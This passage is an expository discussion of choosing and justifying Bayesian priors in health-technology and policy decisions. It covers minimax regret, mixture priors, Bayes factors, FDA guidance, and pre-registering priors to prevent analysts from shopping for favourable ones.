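*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of health technology assessment, recommends examining a range of priors and stating the evidence behind each. Spiegelhalter calls such a range a "community of prior distributions" in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*. The review describes Bayesian analysis as turning an initial opinion into a final one rather than producing a single correct answer.

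Suppose the ministry accepts any normal prior with a mean between 0 and 5 points and a standard deviation between 3 and 6. The posterior means then range from 1.0 to 3.5, on both sides of break-even. The ministry could choose by minimax regret, which minimizes the most it could expect to lose, compared with the better choice, under any prior in the set. Under this rule it should reject the scheme, because adopting it would lose 2 points if the lowest posterior mean is right, while rejecting it would lose only 0.5 points if the highest is right. If the ministry can expand the scheme to part of the country, covering a fifth is better still, because it limits the expected loss to 0.4 points averaged over the whole country.

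This rule still involves a prior. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) refers to a proof by Jörg Stoye that uses the equivalence between minimax regret and maximising expected welfare under a particular worst-case prior. In the ministry's case, the worst-case prior puts 80% weight on the highest posterior mean and 20% on the lowest, so the average is exactly at break-even.

The decision also depends on the limits of the set. If the ministry had allowed prior means from 3 to 8 points instead, the posterior means would have ranged from 2.2 to 5.0, and the minimax-regret choice would have been to adopt. Someone still has to justify the limits, just as they would have to justify a single prior.

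### When the estimate contradicts the prior

Under the panel's prior, the trial's estimate was expected to be about 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 after allowing for the trial's chance error. The estimate of 2 was 0.6 standard deviations lower, so it did not conflict with the prior. However, small trials rarely provide enough evidence to distinguish between two reasonable priors, and the sceptical prior is also consistent with the estimate but leads to the opposite decision.

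If the estimate had been a loss of 8 points, 2.6 standard deviations below the panel's prediction, something would probably be wrong with the forecasts or the trial. The normal formula would still average the prediction and the estimate, giving a loss of 3.3 points with an unchanged standard deviation of 2.4, so the analyst has to check separately whether they conflict.

A mixture prior makes the adjustment automatically. Suppose the ministry gives 80% weight to the panel's prior and 20% to a vague one with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The data then change these weights, as in Finan and Pouzo's averaging of sources. If the trial's estimate is −8, the panel's weight falls to 28% and the posterior mean is −6.2, much closer to the trial's result.

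With the actual estimate of 2, the panel's weight rises to 88%, but the posterior mean is 2.93, so the ministry would reject the scheme. Giving the vague prior a weight of about 11% is enough to change the decision. The FDA describes these weights as the probability that each source applies, and calls choosing them the main difficulty of the method. A mixture protects the ministry against a badly mistaken panel, but the analyst also has to justify the weights.

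The shape of the prior can matter as much as its mean and spread. Suppose the ministry gives a 50% probability to training having no effect and 50% to the panel's prior being right. This combined prior has a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 3.8, almost the same as the halved forecast. But its posterior mean is 1.2 points, compared with 2.18 for the halved forecast, because a trial estimate of 2 points is more likely if the effect is zero than under the panel's prior. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that the prior's shape matters only in the region supported by the data, and here that region includes zero.

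### Three kinds of decision

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. To compare an effect with no effect, the analyst divides the probability of the estimate under the prior by its probability under the null. If the prior is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $g$ standard errors, and the estimate is $z$ standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

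$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}\exp\left\{\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{g^2}{1+g^2}\right\}.$$

The table applies this formula, a posterior probability and a standard test to the same estimate, two standard errors above zero.

| | Prior SD of 1 standard error | 2 standard errors | 10 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior chance that the effect is positive | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Bayes factor in favour of an effect | 1.92 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
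| Two-sided 5% test | Rejects zero | Rejects zero | Rejects zero |

Widening the prior's standard deviation from 2 to 10 standard errors makes a positive effect slightly more probable, but it shifts the Bayes factor from favouring an effect to favouring the null. The wide prior spreads its probability over effects as large as 15 or 20 standard errors, so it gives little probability to an estimate of 2, which is more probable under the null. The Bayes factor falls below 1 when the prior standard deviation passes about 7 standard errors, and approaches zero as the prior widens further. A vague prior is therefore a cautious choice for estimating an effect but strongly favours the null in a Bayes factor. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

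The posterior probability in the table assumes that the effect is not exactly zero, while the Bayes factor compares that assumption with an effect of exactly zero. The ministry needs to know whether the effect is above 3 points, which a Bayes factor against zero does not show. If the ministry uses one anyway, it should base the spread of the prior on forecasts or past effects and never choose it to seem neutral.

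The test in the last row doesn't change. The likelihood ratio in Kasy and Spiess's optimal test is the Bayes factor, but the analyst resets the cut-off for each prior. For a single estimate and a prior centred on zero, the test rejects beyond 1.96 standard errors whatever the prior's width.

A threshold on the posterior mean has no such fixed error rate. If training has no effect, the ministry would still adopt the scheme 27% of the time using the panel's prior, 6% of the time using the sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 4, and almost always using the interim-check prior with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.

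### How freely a prior can shape a valid test

Moving the prior's mean changes a test of fixed size. The next table shows the best two-sided test of zero effect for three priors with different means, each with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Prior mean | Rejects for a gain above | Rejects for a loss above | Power if the true gain is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 10.6 | 51% |
| 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 38% |
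| −5 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 3% |

All three tests falsely reject 5% of the time, and none rejects at the ministry's estimate of 2. But someone with a pessimistic prior would have almost no chance of detecting a worthwhile gain.

The proof of Kasy and Spiess's Proposition 7, that every non-randomised test using the full 5% is optimal under some prior, shows how much freedom the analyst has. For any such test, they construct a prior that assumes every result will arrive. It takes the distribution of the results under the null and multiplies it by 1.95 wherever the test rejects and by 0.95 everywhere else. The total probability is still one:

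$$0.05\times1.95+0.95\times0.95=1.$$

Under this prior, any test of size 5% has an expected power of at least 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%. It can gain up to 5 percentage points more by rejecting in the favoured region, and only a test that rejects throughout that region reaches the full 9.75%.

Proposition 7 covers some absurd tests. For example, it gives a prior under which the best test rejects the hypothesis of zero effect only when the ministry's estimate is within 0.19 points of zero, which happens 5% of the time if training does nothing.

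However, that prior describes the results, and no prior for the treatment effect would produce it. Each possible effect $\tau$ contributes a term proportional to $\exp(\tau y/\sigma^2)$ to the likelihood ratio. Each term is convex in the estimate $y$, so their average is too. The estimates with a low ratio therefore form a single interval, and the best test rejects outside it. The exception is a prior that puts all its weight on zero effect, for which all 5% tests are equally good. With one normally distributed estimate, an analyst who has to state a prior for the effect can only choose how to divide the 5% between gains and losses. Requiring the forecasts as well as the test would therefore expose the absurd plan.

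### What the FDA asks of a prior

The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance asks a company to specify the prior in the trial's protocol and justify its assumptions. A prior that borrows outside information needs a stronger justification. The company should review all relevant evidence, including evidence that favours scepticism, list the sources it left out and why, and explain how it avoided choosing only favourable studies.

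It should also report how many patients' worth of information the prior contains, what happens if the data contradict the prior, and how the results change under a range of reasonable alternatives. The guidance accepts a success rule of the form "the probability that the effect exceeds $a$ is greater than $c$", but the company should justify both $a$ and $c$. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* interprets the guidance as mainly calling for such justification, not just permitting Bayesian methods.

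The guidance gives expert forecasts a modest role. It lists expert consensus as a possible source of information, but suggests formal elicitation mainly for deciding how heavily to rely on earlier data. It also advises companies to consult the agency before starting. A company that wanted to base its prior mainly on a panel's forecasts would probably face hard questions about the forecasts' track record.

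The guidance also calls for checking how a trial would perform if the prior used in the analysis were wrong. Suppose the ministry analyses many trials with the panel's prior and adopts every scheme with a posterior mean above 3 points. If the true effects follow the panel's prior, 85% of the adopted schemes will break even. If they follow the sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 4, only 53% will.

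For trials with uninformative priors, the FDA accepts success criteria that keep false positives at the usual one-sided 2.5%. It does not recommend using the false-positive rate to measure how much an informative prior influences the result, because that rate assumes zero effect, which may be unlikely under the prior. Gelman, Erik van Zwet and Witold Więcek make the same argument in a medical journal. The argument is good when the prior summarises evidence that everyone accepts. But if the prior comes from someone who wants the drug approved, the false-positive rate is still worth knowing because it doesn't require trusting that person.

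### Shopping for a prior

The statisticians Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd object to the guidance partly because priors specific to a company or investigator could reduce objectivity. Gelman replies that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior, so analysts should disclose the prior and show the results without it. A reader of his blog sees the problem as a conflict of interest rather than subjectivity, and asks why a regulator would let the company choose the prior. Gelman would let the company choose if it justifies its choice, since companies already choose the statistical model and the effect size used to plan the trial. He agrees that unlimited choice without vetting would be a conflict of interest.

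Registering the prior before the trial is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on the kind of decision. For a test of fixed size, registration is essential because it stops the analyst from choosing the test after seeing the estimate. An analyst who could wait for the estimate and then choose a one-sided 5% test in the matching direction would reject a true null 10% of the time. One who could choose any test of size 5% could always find one that rejects.

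An analyst who chooses the prior after seeing the results can raise the Bayes factor for an effect only up to a limit. If the estimate is two standard errors from zero, that limit is 7.4, reached by a prior that puts all its probability on the estimate itself. An analyst who wants to support the null can make the Bayes factor as small as they like by choosing a wide enough prior. Registration prevents both, provided it fixes the prior's spread as well as its mean.

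Registering the prior in advance gives the least protection when the ministry's decision depends on whether the posterior mean passes a threshold. A high forecast with a small standard deviation always makes adoption more likely, so a contractor who wants the scheme adopted can register such a prior before the trial begins. For example, the ministry's three forecasts average 5 points however the analyst measures their spread. The ministry will adopt a useless scheme half the time if the analyst uses only the disagreement between the experts, which has a variance of 6, and 23% of the time if the analyst uses the equal-weight mixture, which has a variance of 22.

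The ministry therefore has to control both who supplies the prior and when. It can appoint the panel itself, fix the formula that turns forecasts into a prior, and specify a sceptical prior that the contractor must also report. It should also register the break-even threshold, since lowering it from 3 points to 2.5 would help the scheme more than raising the forecast by a point. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) suggests a "normative pre-analysis plan", in which researchers fix the policies under consideration, the welfare measure, the estimator and the decision rule before collecting data. If the ministry adds the alternative priors to that plan, nobody can choose them later to make the decision look more secure than it is.
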